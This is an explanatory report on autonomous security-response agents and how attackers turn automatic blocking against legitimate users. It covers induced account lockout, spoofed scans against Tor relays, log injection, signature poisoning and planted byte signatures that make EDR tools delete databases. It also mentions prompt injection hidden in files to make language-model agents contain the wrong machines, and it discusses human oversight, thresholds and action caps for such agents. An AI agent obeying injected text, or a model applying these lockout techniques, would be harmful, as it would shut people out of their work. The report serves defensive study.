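# When autonomous security agents should hand over to a human, and how attackers can turn automatic blocking against legitimate users

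## What automated security response is and how it can lock out legitimate users

Automated security response is the use of software to act against a suspected attack on an organisation's computers, accounts or network without waiting for a person to decide. The software can suspend an employee's account, cut a laptop off from the network or block an internet address, sometimes within seconds of an alert. It works alongside the security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches for and investigates attacks. A *response agent* is software, with or without a language model, that decides on and carries out these actions.

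An automated action that shuts out an intruder will also shut out an employee if the software picks the wrong account. An attacker who learns what triggers the software may be able to trigger it on purpose. Both cases result in a *self-inflicted lockout*, in which the organisation's own defences block legitimate users.

### The response cycle

A response agent works in a cycle. It starts with *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and alerts that show things such as who signed in and from where, which programs started, and which machines exchanged data. The agent picks out events that look like an attack, decides whether the evidence is strong enough to act on and which action fits, and then acts. The effects of the action show up in the telemetry, and the cycle begins again. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, works in roughly this way. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from machines,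 identities, email and online applications into a single incident, works out which assets the attacker controls, and disables or contains them.

A Microsoft case study gives the timing of an automated response at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center (SOC). A user had opened a malicious file, which misused a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more harmful code. At 09:23:20, two independent detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender correlated the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, and at 09:25:02 selected only that machine for isolation. The command started at 09:25:16 and took effect at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts. Defender took 102 of those seconds to reach the decision and 26 to carry it out. Waiting for a person's approval would have added to the total. The case is a vendor's success story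 about its own product, and the timing starts at the alerts, not when the user opened the file. It still shows how little time the process leaves for a person to review the decision.

Isolating a machine is one form of *containment*, an action that cuts off a suspected account, machine, address or file to stop an attack spreading. An isolated machine keeps its connection to the security service but loses nearly all others. Suspending an account stops everyone, including its owner, from signing in with it. Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* lists both among the actions Defender takes by itself. Blocking an address makes a firewall discard traffic from it, and quarantining a file moves it to where no program can open or run it.

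These actions differ in *blast radius*, the number of users, machines or services each can affect. Suspending an account usually stops one person's work, unless the account also runs the payroll. Blocking one IP address can cut off a whole office that shares it, and quarantining one file can stop every machine that needs the file to start.

Most containment is reversible, but users still lose access for the hours it lasts. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can re-enable a disabled user or release a contained device after investigating. The isolation at QNET had a built-in automatic release.

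### From firewall rules to language-model agents

Automatic containment is much older than language models. By 2001, some intrusion detectors, programs that search network traffic or system logs for signs of attack, could already reconfigure a firewall automatically. *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divided their responses into passive ones, which notify people, and active ones, which gather more evidence, break a connection or change the rules on routers and firewalls. Many commercial products of the time only raised alarms. The guide also noted that detectors could not normally block a person, only the address from which the attacker appeared to come. Containment today still acts on an account or a machine rather than the person using it, so it blocks the wrong person whenever that account or machine belongs to someone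 other than the attacker.

Three years later, administrators could download the same capability for free as Snortsam, an add-on to the open-source intrusion detector Snort that made firewalls block an address for anything from seconds to years. Syngress' *Active Response* (2004), a chapter in a Snort handbook, describes the add-on and treats *false positives*, harmless events or users that the software mistakes for attacks, as unavoidable because legitimate traffic can share features with malicious traffic. The chapter gives the risk of "self-imposed DoS", a denial of service that an organisation inflicts on itself, as a main reason many companies hesitated to use automatic blocking. It also warns that attackers could cause this by faking the source of their traffic.

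Scripted playbooks came next. Each is a fixed sequence of steps for one type of alert, such as disabling the account, opening a ticket and notifying the manager. They are predictable, which makes them easier to audit, but they take no account of circumstances, so the same script will disable the account of an intern or of the only administrator on duty. *AgentSOC* (2026), which presents a design for a language-model response system, argues that static playbooks struggle to adjust to changing conditions in a company or to tell high-impact interventions from low-impact ones.

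The security industry is turning to language-model agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with older monitoring, which compares events with fixed thresholds and predefined rules. An agent can remember earlier events, widen its search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs before it reaches a conclusion. The model itself need not add much delay. In the AgentSOC prototype, it took an average of 480 milliseconds to respond.

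Companies now sell such agents as finished products. Blackpoint Cyber, a security-monitoring firm, made one generally available in July 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Fairfield (2026) reported in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* that the agent contains hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in as little as 21 seconds. For months before the release, the agent only recommended actions, and analysts checked whether they would have done the same. In November, Microsoft made Perception, a platform that coordinates several security agents, generally available, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*.

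People who work in SOCs are less sure. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. They were still willing to adopt the tools, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the doubts concern models that newer ones have since replaced, though the competitive pressure has hardly eased.

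### The case for speed and the case for caution

Speed matters because once an intruder spreads beyond the first machine or account, defenders have to work out how many others need cleaning. The usual measure is breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and the move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks intrusions, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. It called the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes the year before.

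A team that needs half an hour to pick up an alert is too slow for the average intruder, who breaks out in 29 minutes. QNET's 128 seconds would have been easily fast enough for the average case, but too slow for the fastest. But an average of 29 minutes also means that in many intrusions a person who answers within five minutes is still in time. The average doesn't show what share of intrusions break out in under five minutes, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

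Attackers are automating too, so the times may shorten further. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed application credentials, and then to carry out further steps inside the organisations they had compromised.

Automated response calls for caution because it can itself cause an outage. An agent can repeat one error across every account it controls before anyone has read the first complaint, while a person who suspends accounts by hand makes errors one at a time and notices when users start to complain. High accuracy only partly solves this problem. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only on verdicts that it keeps at 99% precision, so about one in a hundred isolated machines should turn out to be healthy. That is a very good rate for a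 company that isolates a machine or two a month, but it may not hold when a faulty update corrupts the evidence or an attacker fabricates it.

### Three causes of a self-inflicted lockout

Security software that works as designed can still wrongly flag harmless behaviour, because much legitimate work looks suspicious. An engineer who logs into unfamiliar servers at night, for example, may be stealing data or repairing a failure. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, included harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as incident repairs, nightly backups and new software, in a simulation of a large technology company with 200 staff and 343 devices. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the simulated attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. A more elaborate system, which combined evidence across many logs and used the language model Gemini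 4 at the end, found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. These false positives were alerts for analysts to read, but an agent authorised to act on all of them would have disrupted somebody's work each time.

A faulty configuration is an error in the settings, an update or the data that feeds the defence. Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, went wrong in this way in April 2025. Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have stored only data about the tokens. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* reports that Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which set off false alerts that the users' credentials had leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* says that administrators at various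 organisations reported mass lockouts, some of them affecting accounts with unique passwords.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the tokens, so by its account the lockouts happened without an attacker. Many administrators blamed a new leaked-credential feature, MACE Credential Revocation, that arrived the same weekend. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that one of them found the feature had appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00 on Saturday 19 April, the morning of the lockout. Microsoft, however, dated its false alerts to the Sunday. The token error may therefore be only part of the explanation, and customers could not have anticipated either the error or the new feature's arrival.

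The remaining cause is provocation, in which an attacker deliberately makes innocent users look guilty. Sometimes the attacker only has to type wrong passwords into somebody else's account. Other methods falsify the evidence. *Spoofing* fakes the apparent source of a message or network packet, so that the defence attributes it to the real owner of that address. *Prompt injection* changes what a language model does by planting text in material the model reads. *OpenSec* (2026) predicts that attackers will hide such text in malicious files specifically to cause wrongful containment.

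The cause of a lockout determines which remedy works. Plain mistakes happen at a fairly steady rate, which an organisation can measure and reduce by improving detection. Configuration faults tend to lock out many users at once, and end when somebody finds and reverses the change. In a provoked lockout, the attacker chooses the users and the time, and may target administrators during a real break-in. The attacker can also lock the accounts again as soon as staff restore them. A low error rate measured on last month's traffic is little protection against this, because the attacker is looking for inputs that the measurement missed.

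### How people keep control of the agent

Organisations can usually choose a level of automation between full and none. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person must approve an action before it happens. In a *human-on-the-loop* arrangement, the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action, as with the isolation at QNET. Many systems use both, depending on the action or the strength of the evidence. The *confidence threshold* is the estimated probability of attack above which the agent may act without approval. Below it, the agent can wait for more evidence or pass the decision to a person (*escalation*). The AgentSOC design instead escalates according to the severity of the action, and requires human approval for high-risk actions.

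Thresholds and approvals apply to one case at a time, so a pattern of many small errors can go unnoticed. An *action cap* addresses this by limiting how many automatic actions the agent may take in a period, or what share of users or machines it may affect, however convincing each case looks. When the agent crosses a limit, it can enter *safe mode*, in which it has less authority and leaves disruptive actions to people. Those people must still be able to sign in, so organisations keep a *break-glass account*, an emergency account outside the normal controls that administrators can use to regain access.

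### An example company

For example, a hypothetical company has 2,000 user accounts, and on a given day attackers control two of them. The company's detector flags 90% of compromised accounts and 0.1% of uncompromised ones, and its response agent suspends every flagged account without human approval.

On an average day the agent then suspends 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 compromised accounts and 0.001 × 1,998 ≈ 2 innocent ones, about four in total. The detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but innocent accounts outnumber compromised ones by 999 to 1, so slightly more than half of the suspensions are wrong. The detector also misses one compromised account every five days on average.

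A help desk can cope with two wrongful suspensions a day, or about 730 a year, and the company might reasonably accept them in exchange for stopping nine account thefts in ten. But the 0.1% rate depends on how innocent employees normally behave. If an attacker finds a way to make their accounts look compromised, these settings would let the agent suspend all 2,000.

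## Deliberate failed logins and account lockout

Account lockout is the simplest form of automatic containment. A login service counts the wrong passwords entered for each account and refuses further logins to that account when the count reaches a limit. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) describes the three Windows settings: how many failures lock the account, how long the lock lasts, and how long after a failure the count returns to zero. A successful login also clears the count.

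While an account is locked, even the correct password fails. If the service still accepted it, an attacker could keep guessing until one guess worked. The lock therefore keeps out the owner as well as the attacker, and anyone who knows the username can trigger it. Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* warns that an attacker might lock every account in an organisation without any privileges or even a login there.

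MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists this attack as *CAPEC-2*, "Inducing Account Lockout", and rates its likelihood as high and the skill required as low. MITRE's example is eBay, which displayed the user ID of the highest bidder. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could lock that bidder out by entering three wrong passwords under the ID, then win with a higher bid because the bidder could not respond.

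Even where an administrator has switched off the lockout counter, a response agent that suspends an account because of failed logins alone lets an attacker lock out the owner by deliberately entering wrong passwords. A burst of failed logins is good evidence that somebody is trying to get into the account, but it does little to show that they have succeeded.

### The arithmetic of a low and a high limit

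A low limit on failed logins works well against guessing. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026), a cryptography paper, puts the strength of passwords at about 10 bits when an attacker tries a few popular ones on many accounts. Each guess then has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of success, or roughly 0.1%. Five guesses at an account would succeed about 0.5% of the time. A hundred would succeed less than 10% of the time, because attackers try the most popular passwords first and later guesses are less likely to work.

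Other estimates are similar. Johnson (2020), in *Passlab*, calculated from a leaked password list that trying the eight most common passwords would open a random account less than 2% of the time. Blocki and Zhang (2020), in *DALock*, simulated a limit of ten failed logins and found that the attacker got into about 1% of accounts.

An attacker can lock an account just by making enough failed login attempts. In *Twist the Nozzle on Password Spraying*, the security company Huntress reports observing more than 81 million login attempts from one campaign in two weeks of June 2026, an average of 67 a second. The table applies that rate to a company with 2,000 accounts.

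| | Limit of 5 failures | Limit of 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing a password before the account locks | about 0.5% | up to 10% |
| Accounts guessed, out of 2,000 | about 10 | up to 200 |
| Failed logins needed to lock all 2,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Time needed at 67 attempts a second | 2.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Accounts the attacker could keep locked if each lock lasts 15 minutes | about 12,000 | about 600 |

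The last row follows from the 60,300 failed logins that the attacker can produce every 15 minutes. A higher limit makes it harder to keep a whole company locked out. Margosis argued that a limit of 5 or 50 makes no difference to deliberate lockout because software reaches either number quickly, but that is true only of the first lockout. If only an administrator can unlock the accounts, the attacker doesn't need to keep going, and Margosis warned that the attack could then be crippling.

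The guessing figures probably overstate the risk to a well-run company. Huntress counted 78 compromised accounts in those two weeks, about one for every million attempts. Some of the attempts may have targeted accounts that did not exist or that required more than a password.

Temporary locks also let the attacker resume guessing. With a limit of 5 failed logins and a lock of 15 minutes, an attacker gets 20 guesses an hour at each account, or 480 a day, while the owner can hardly log in. Microsoft's recommended limit for Windows has moved from 50 to 5 and then to 10. Margosis attributes the last change to the many accidental lockouts that support engineers had seen, particularly as people acquired more devices. For example, a phone that keeps trying an old saved password can lock its owner out.

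### What the standards require

Official limits on failed logins differ more than thirtyfold. The US defence rule for Entra ID, as reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), allows three failures in 15 minutes, then locks the account for at least 15 minutes. Tenable's *1.2.2 Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set to '5 or fewer invalid logon attempt(s), but not 0'*, an audit check for Windows, allows up to five.

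NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the final text of SP 800-63B-4, set the rules for logging in to US government services. After at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, the service must disable the authenticator, which is whatever the user logs in with, such as a password or a code generator. If the failed attempts involved two authenticators, it must disable both. The owner then has to register them with the account again, which is much more trouble than waiting out a 15-minute lockout.

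Temoshok and colleagues chose a limit of 100 failed logins to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. In their example of a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, 100 guesses have a 0.01% chance of success. The chance could be up to a thousand times higher for popular passwords. The guidelines permit a lower limit, and an organisation that allows weak passwords has reason to set one.

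The guidelines also suggest ways to avoid locking out the real user. A service may ask for proof that the visitor is not a bot before each attempt, impose waits that grow from, for example, 30 seconds to an hour as failed attempts approach the limit, or check whether the IP address, location, timing and browser fit the user's habits. After a successful login, it should disregard the earlier failures. These measures are all optional, so a service can comply fully and still let a stranger disable someone's password with 100 wrong guesses.

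NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes AC-7, which lets each organisation set its own limit on failed logins. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7* reproduces NIST's accompanying explanation that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of "the potential for denial of service". A temporary lock limits the harm from one burst of failed logins, but the attacker can send another. Confusingly, NIST adds in the same text that automatic unlocking is "generally not permitted", with exceptions for operational need. CSF Tools' *03.01.08* reproduces a parallel NIST requirement that includes the statement about temporary lockouts but omits the one about automatic unlocking.

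### A test of 182 websites

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*, tested how large sites handled failed logins. Of the 500 most popular websites in the United States, they could test 182. Many of the others had no user accounts, or required a phone number or credit card to open one. The researchers registered their own accounts and had a program enter wrong passwords up to about 100 times in a row, at intervals from 8 seconds to 17 minutes. They also switched accounts, changed their internet address and cleared their browser cookies to find out which of these affected the site's count of failed logins.

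On 131 sites (72%), the program could make 100 failed attempts on one account without being blocked. On 112 of these it only had to space its attempts far enough apart, and on the other 19 it also had to change its address. The remaining 51 sites stopped the guessing. Of these, 23 showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and let the user continue after solving it. The other 28 locked the account and refused even the correct password.

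Those 28 sites, 15% of the total, were well protected against guessing, but anyone could lock their customers out. The 131 did not expose customers to lockout but were poorly protected against guessing. The 23 with a CAPTCHA avoided both problems, at least against an attacker whose software could not solve it.

The figures are eight years old and describe consumer websites, which may differ from company networks. Lu and colleagues also did not measure how long the locks lasted, so some of the 28 sites may have locked owners out only briefly. But many owners had to reset their password or phone customer service.

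### Mass lockouts in practice

The best-documented mass lockouts were a side effect of malware designed for other purposes. In June 2017 IBM reported that QakBot, a program built to steal from business bank accounts, had locked hundreds to thousands of users out of their companies' networks in quick succession. The affected organisations used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. To spread from an infected machine, QakBot tried lists of weak passwords on other people's accounts, and under some lockout settings the failed logins locked those accounts. IBM recommended keeping an emergency account, now called a break-glass account, for such cases.

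Later campaigns have carried the same risk on a larger scale. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, reported a worldwide rise in password guessing against remote-access services from March 2024. The attempts came through Tor and other services that hide the source of traffic, and Talos warned that they could cause lockouts. Guessing can also shut people out without a lockout counter. Cisco describes a flaw in its firewalls, since fixed, that let a flood of login requests use up a device's resources. Valid users then could not connect, and a higher limit on failed logins would not have helped.

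Documented cases of deliberate lockout are much harder to find. IBM and Talos both describe lockouts as a side effect of guessing, and MITRE gives neither a date nor a source for its auction example. False alerts about leaked credentials caused the Entra ID lockouts of April 2025, so those were neither deliberate nor a side effect of guessing. Still, QakBot showed that failed logins from a single infected network can accidentally lock out thousands of people, so an attacker could do the same deliberately.

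### Remedies and what they leave exposed

Growing delays make the attacker wait longer after each failure. With waits in NIST's suggested range, an attacker would need between 50 minutes and four days to reach 100 failures, and the count would restart if the owner logged in meanwhile. But if the wait applies to the whole account, the owner has to wait too. Once the wait reaches an hour, the attacker can renew it with one wrong password an hour.

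A per-source limit counts failed logins from each internet address. To prevent lockout, MITRE recommends considering the address as well as the username, so that an attacker in one place does not lock out the owner in another. Lu and colleagues, who were mainly addressing password guessing, recommend counting by account alone because attackers can change their addresses and cookies. A service can keep both counts if it blocks only the offending address and responds to a high count on the account with an extra check.

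Blocking an address shuts out everyone who shares it, and on Cisco's firewalls the block stays until an administrator removes it. Cisco's feature also covers only IPv4, the older form of internet address, while a campaign Huntress observed against a Microsoft service came from a range of newer IPv6 addresses. Attackers can also avoid being blocked by spacing out their attempts. MITRE's *Brute Force* describes a campaign that made a single attempt in 24 hours, which is too slow to trigger most failed-login counters, although an attack at that pace locks nobody out.

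A service that recognises an owner's devices and locations can treat the owner differently from a stranger. Microsoft's smart lockout, which is always on in Entra ID, counts failed logins from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. An attacker abroad can therefore trigger a lockout for unfamiliar locations while the owner continues to log in from the office. By default, the lockout starts after ten failures and lasts one minute at first, then longer. Smart lockout also ignores repeats of the same wrong password, so a phone that keeps submitting an outdated password doesn't lock its owner out. This feature is unavailable where Entra ID passes passwords to a company's own servers for checking.

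Those servers usually have their own lockout counter, which an attacker could trigger through the cloud. Microsoft therefore advises setting the local limit at two or three times the cloud limit, so that the cloud service stops the guessing first. An employee who is travelling can still be locked out, because the attacker's failures and the employee's login both come from unfamiliar locations. Microsoft does not promise that smart lockout will never lock out a genuine user. Locked-out users can reset their own password and get back in at once if they have set up a way to prove who they are. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros regained access the same way after the false alerts of 2025.

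Blocki and Zhang proposed a lockout rule that considers how popular the wrong passwords are as well as how many there have been. An owner who misremembers an unusual password adds almost nothing to the count, but an attacker who tries two very common ones locks the account. In their simulations, this cut unwanted lockouts of accounts not under attack to 0.08%, compared with 4% under a limit of three failures. The method looks worse than an ordinary counter at preventing deliberate lockout, because an attacker needs only two well-chosen wrong passwords.

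After too many failed logins, a system can require an extra check instead of blocking the account, so the owner can continue by solving a CAPTCHA or using a second factor such as a code sent to a phone. Lu and colleagues recommend this approach, and found one shop, Best Buy, that asked for a second factor only after the failures had passed the limit. A CAPTCHA is weaker because attackers can pay people to solve it and software has become good at solving it too. A second factor is much harder for a stranger to pass, but it shuts out owners who never set one up or have lost their phone. AC-7 also mentions a restricted mode that leaves a user with limited capabilities, which would let an employee do some work while the attack continues.

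Logins without passwords can remove the need for lockout. When an administrator requires a smart card for a Windows account, Windows replaces the stored password with a random value, leaving no password to guess. Margosis advises switching lockout off for these accounts because it would protect nothing and could still lock the owner out. An administrator who commented on his article reported lockouts across many accounts when first requiring the cards, so the changeover needs care. After that, the main weakness is the recovery process for people who lose their card. If that process relies on a password, the organisation again has to limit guesses, and an attacker can again use the limit to lock people out.

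## Forged evidence that gets legitimate addresses, traffic and files blocked

Some attackers falsify evidence so that an automatic defence blocks or deletes something harmless. They can make a server appear to scan other people's networks, or get a fragment of malware stored in a healthy database. This differs from locking an account by entering wrong passwords, where the failed logins are real.

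Engineers have long had a rule that a system should block a party only on evidence that others could not have forged in its name. In February 2000, members of a mailing list on firewalls discussed how an intrusion detector could block addresses without attackers turning it against innocent ones. One member suggested acting only on attacks that need two-way communication. Graham (2000), in *Automated IDS response*, replied that his company's product already ignored a lone probe, partly because anyone could fake the probe's source, and started blocking only when the user's own machine had answered a probe. Designers of security software have often broken this rule, usually by overlooking how much of their evidence came from outsiders.

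### Spoofed packets and the Tor relays

Every packet on the internet carries a source address, which the sending computer fills in and can falsify. Replies go to that address, so a spoofer, who uses a false one, never sees them. This normally prevents the spoofer from completing a connection under TCP, the protocol behind web pages and remote logins. A TCP connection opens with three packets: a request, the server's reply, and a confirmation containing a number from that reply. A spoofer can send the request but doesn't learn the number needed for the confirmation.

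Forged connection requests alone can get legitimate servers taken offline. Attackers often look for targets by port scanning, which means requesting connections to many machines to see which services answer, so some security services treat even a few unexpected requests as hostile. In October 2024 an attacker exploited this against Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that conceals who is communicating with whom. The attacker sent requests to machines around the world and gave the relays' addresses as the source. Security services that detected the requests sent automatic complaints to the companies hosting the relays, and some of those companies took relays offline.

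According to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the complaints began on 20 October. The first ones were about the directory authorities, which maintain the list of relays. Most of the spoofing imitated non-exit relays, which pass traffic within the Tor network and would not normally connect to an outside login service.

Relay operators worked out from their own records that their addresses were being spoofed. The operator who started the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* found that four machines were receiving replies to connections they had never opened. Another operator wrote in the same thread in November 2024 that they had blocked a server from sending anything to the network it was accused of attacking, but a new complaint about attacks on that network arrived six days later.

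The Tor community traced the source of the packets with help from InterSecLab and GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, and got it shut down on 7 November. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that it is unclear who was behind the attack.

The Tor Project said that only a few relays had gone offline temporarily and that users had noticed nothing. Operators who replied to the announcement, *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), were less sure about the damage. One had lost ten servers at once and got two back, but thought the hosting company might have had other reasons too. Another asked for a count of lost relays, since most operators were not on the mailing list. The Tor network probably came through well, but some volunteers who run it lost their servers because of traffic they had not sent.

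Several companies could have stopped the attack. A hosting company can discard outgoing packets whose source address does not belong to its network, which is called egress filtering. But a member of the mailing list pointed out that the attacker needs only one hosting company that doesn't do this, and the victims have no control over that company.

The services that sent the complaints could have waited for completed connections before complaining. The German hosting company Hetzner forwarded a complaint about just nine connection attempts over two days. SecurityWeek reports that WatchDogCyberDefense, which sent many of the complaints, said afterwards that it had begun work on identifying spoofed addresses. The relays' hosts were in the best position to check, because any packets a relay really sent would have passed through their own equipment.

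### Attacker text in log files

A completed connection gives a server the visitor's real address, but the server's defences can still end up acting on the wrong one. DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban are free tools that read a server's login records and block addresses with too many failures. In *Log injection* (2007), the security researcher Daniel Cid showed that an outsider could make all three block an address of the outsider's choice.

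The login service recorded each failure as a line of text containing the visitor's real address and text the visitor had supplied, such as a username. The blocking tools searched the line for phrases that normally accompany a failed login, and took the address next to them. They did not check whether the phrase came from the login service or the visitor, so a visitor could supply text that resembled a failure record for somebody else and get that person blocked instead.

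DenyHosts, which had more than 6,000 users, needed five such entries under its default settings. It also accepted a word that stood for every address, so Cid could make it refuse remote logins from the whole internet. He noted in his announcement that this overrode the administrator's list of addresses never to block. An administrator who relied on that list to keep access would have been locked out too.

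The developers of fail2ban and BlockHosts fixed their tools. DenyHosts had no official fix when Cid published, but he supplied a one-character correction that made the tool check where the phrase appeared in the line. Ormandy (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, thought such corrections left the main problem in place. He called the design "simply fundamentally flawed" because even an ordinary user of the server could usually write false entries in its log. He had reported several similar attacks the year before and warned the developers to expect more. He advised administrators to enforce strong passwords and ignore the failed guesses. He advised those who insisted on blocking to use the system's separate record of failed logins, which stores the username and address in fixed fields.

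Ormandy had the stronger argument. Correcting a search phrase closes one gap, but the next change to the log's wording may open another. Fixed fields separate what the server observed from what the visitor typed. A response agent needs the same separation in its telemetry, especially if a language model reads it.

### Poisoned signature generation

Some defences block traffic by its content instead of its source, by checking it against signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks. In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could spread faster than people could write signatures, so researchers built systems to generate signatures automatically. Such a system collects suspicious traffic, builds a signature from what the samples have in common, and sends it to a filter at the edge of the network.

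Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker can use automatic signature generators to block a network's legitimate traffic. The attacker sends traffic that looks suspicious but contains something from the network's legitimate traffic, such as part of an ordinary request for a web page. The generator turns that part into a signature, and the filter then discards real requests for the page.

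The same two researchers argued in 2007 that checking each new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic, and rejecting any that match, does not solve the problem. They designed two attacks that this check could not stop and tried them on two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. They estimated that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

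Testing new signatures against a sample of legitimate traffic can fail because that traffic is varied and keeps changing. Suppose that a website has 1,000 equally popular pages, and that the filter accepts a new signature if it matches no more than 0.1% of the sample. A signature that blocks a single page will pass. After a hundred such signatures, each for a different page, the filter discards a tenth of all legitimate requests. A signature aimed at a page that isn't online yet would also pass, because the sample contains no requests for that page. A larger sample helps with rarely visited pages but not with new ones.

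A better test is to send the suspicious traffic to a closely monitored copy of the software it targets, and call it an attack only if it takes control of that copy. This rules out harmless traffic that merely looks suspicious. But an attacker can pad a genuine attack with ordinary content, and the generator may build its signature from the padding because the test doesn't identify which part of the traffic is malicious.

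Language models now do this work as well. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes agents that write and repair rules for Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. The repair agent's instructions present the samples as variants of one attack and direct it to focus on what they share. A language model may recognise that an everyday browser header is harmless, which the older generators could not do. But the instructions also describe all of its input as attack traffic, and an attacker would choose the padding with that in mind.

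GRIDAI's agents choose between new rules that raised the correct alert on the attack traffic by comparing their generalisation, conciseness, robustness and value in deployment. A rule that detects an attack correctly may still raise alerts on normal traffic. An organisation can check for this more safely by letting a new rule only raise alerts for a few days before it can block anything. During that time, the rule will run on some of the traffic that was missing from any stored sample.

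### Malware signatures planted in ordinary data

Antivirus software also uses signatures, in this case short sequences of bytes found in known malware. A harmless file that happens to contain one of these sequences looks malicious too. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) asked whether an outsider could insert such a sequence into a harmless file. They work for SafeBreach, which sells security testing, and studied endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual machines and remove threats from them.

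Outsiders can add text to many files on a server without breaking in. A web server's log records the text each visitor's browser sends to identify itself, and a website's database stores whatever name a new customer enters when registering. Bar and Cohen found sequences short and plain enough to pass through such fields unchanged. One sequence triggered both Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's EDR product for Linux.

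In tests, a single web request made Defender delete a server's log. Registering a user under a specially chosen name made Defender delete the whole database behind the website. The damage was so extensive because a database keeps many customers' records together, and Defender acted on whole files. Defender could even delete its own record of detections, which investigators would need to find out what had happened.

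Not every product was vulnerable. AVG and Avast scanned only files with certain extensions, and Trend Micro reacted only if the sequence was at the very start of a file. Bar and Cohen reported that products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which relied on machine learning, were not affected. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* says that Palo Alto's product appeared susceptible, but the researchers' own accounts are the better source for their results.

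Microsoft's first two fixes were incomplete. The researchers reported the flaw in January 2023, and GCVE's *CVE-2023-24860* (2023), a public vulnerability record, dates the first fix to 11 April. That fix stopped the deletion of several types of database and of the Windows event log, but not of web-server logs. In their later presentation, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, Bar and Cohen described how they then deleted a MySQL database that used an older storage format. Microsoft issued a second fix in December 2023, but the researchers bypassed that too. They listed MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases as still open to remote deletion.

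The second fix had the side effect of making Defender trust files that resembled a certain kind of database file, and the researchers found that real malware could imitate the format to escape detection. Any exception made to protect legitimate data from a defence carries the same risk.

The researchers and the vendors disagreed about how serious this was. According to Bar and Cohen, Microsoft classed the deletions that were still possible after the first fix as a moderate denial of service that it might fix later. But when Microsoft published the second fix, it rated the flaw "Important", with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft wrote in its advisory that an attacker didn't need an account or any action by a user. It knew of no real attacks, but put the flaw in its "Exploitation More Likely" category, for flaws that attackers would find comparatively attractive and feasible to exploit.

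After the third report, Microsoft replied that it had made several improvements and that its approach struck "a good balance" between risk and the protection customers expect. It added that customers could set Defender to take no automatic action. Kaspersky told the researchers that the problem was not a security vulnerability, though it planned improvements. According to their presentation, Kaspersky released no fix, but Techzine reports that one came later.

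Techzine also writes that attackers must first have access to the files or databases. This is true only in a weak sense, because Bar and Cohen got their access through a registration form open to anyone. Microsoft's advisory supports Bar and Cohen on this point.

An organisation can reduce the harm by having the software quarantine suspicious files instead of deleting them. Staff can then restore a quarantined database, although the website will be down until they do. Backups that the antivirus software cannot reach protect against deletion. Excluding the database folder from scans would also work, but the software would then miss any real malware there.

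### Blocking an address that many people share

Even when the evidence of an attack is genuine, blocking the address it came from can block innocent people who share that address. The older IPv4 format allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

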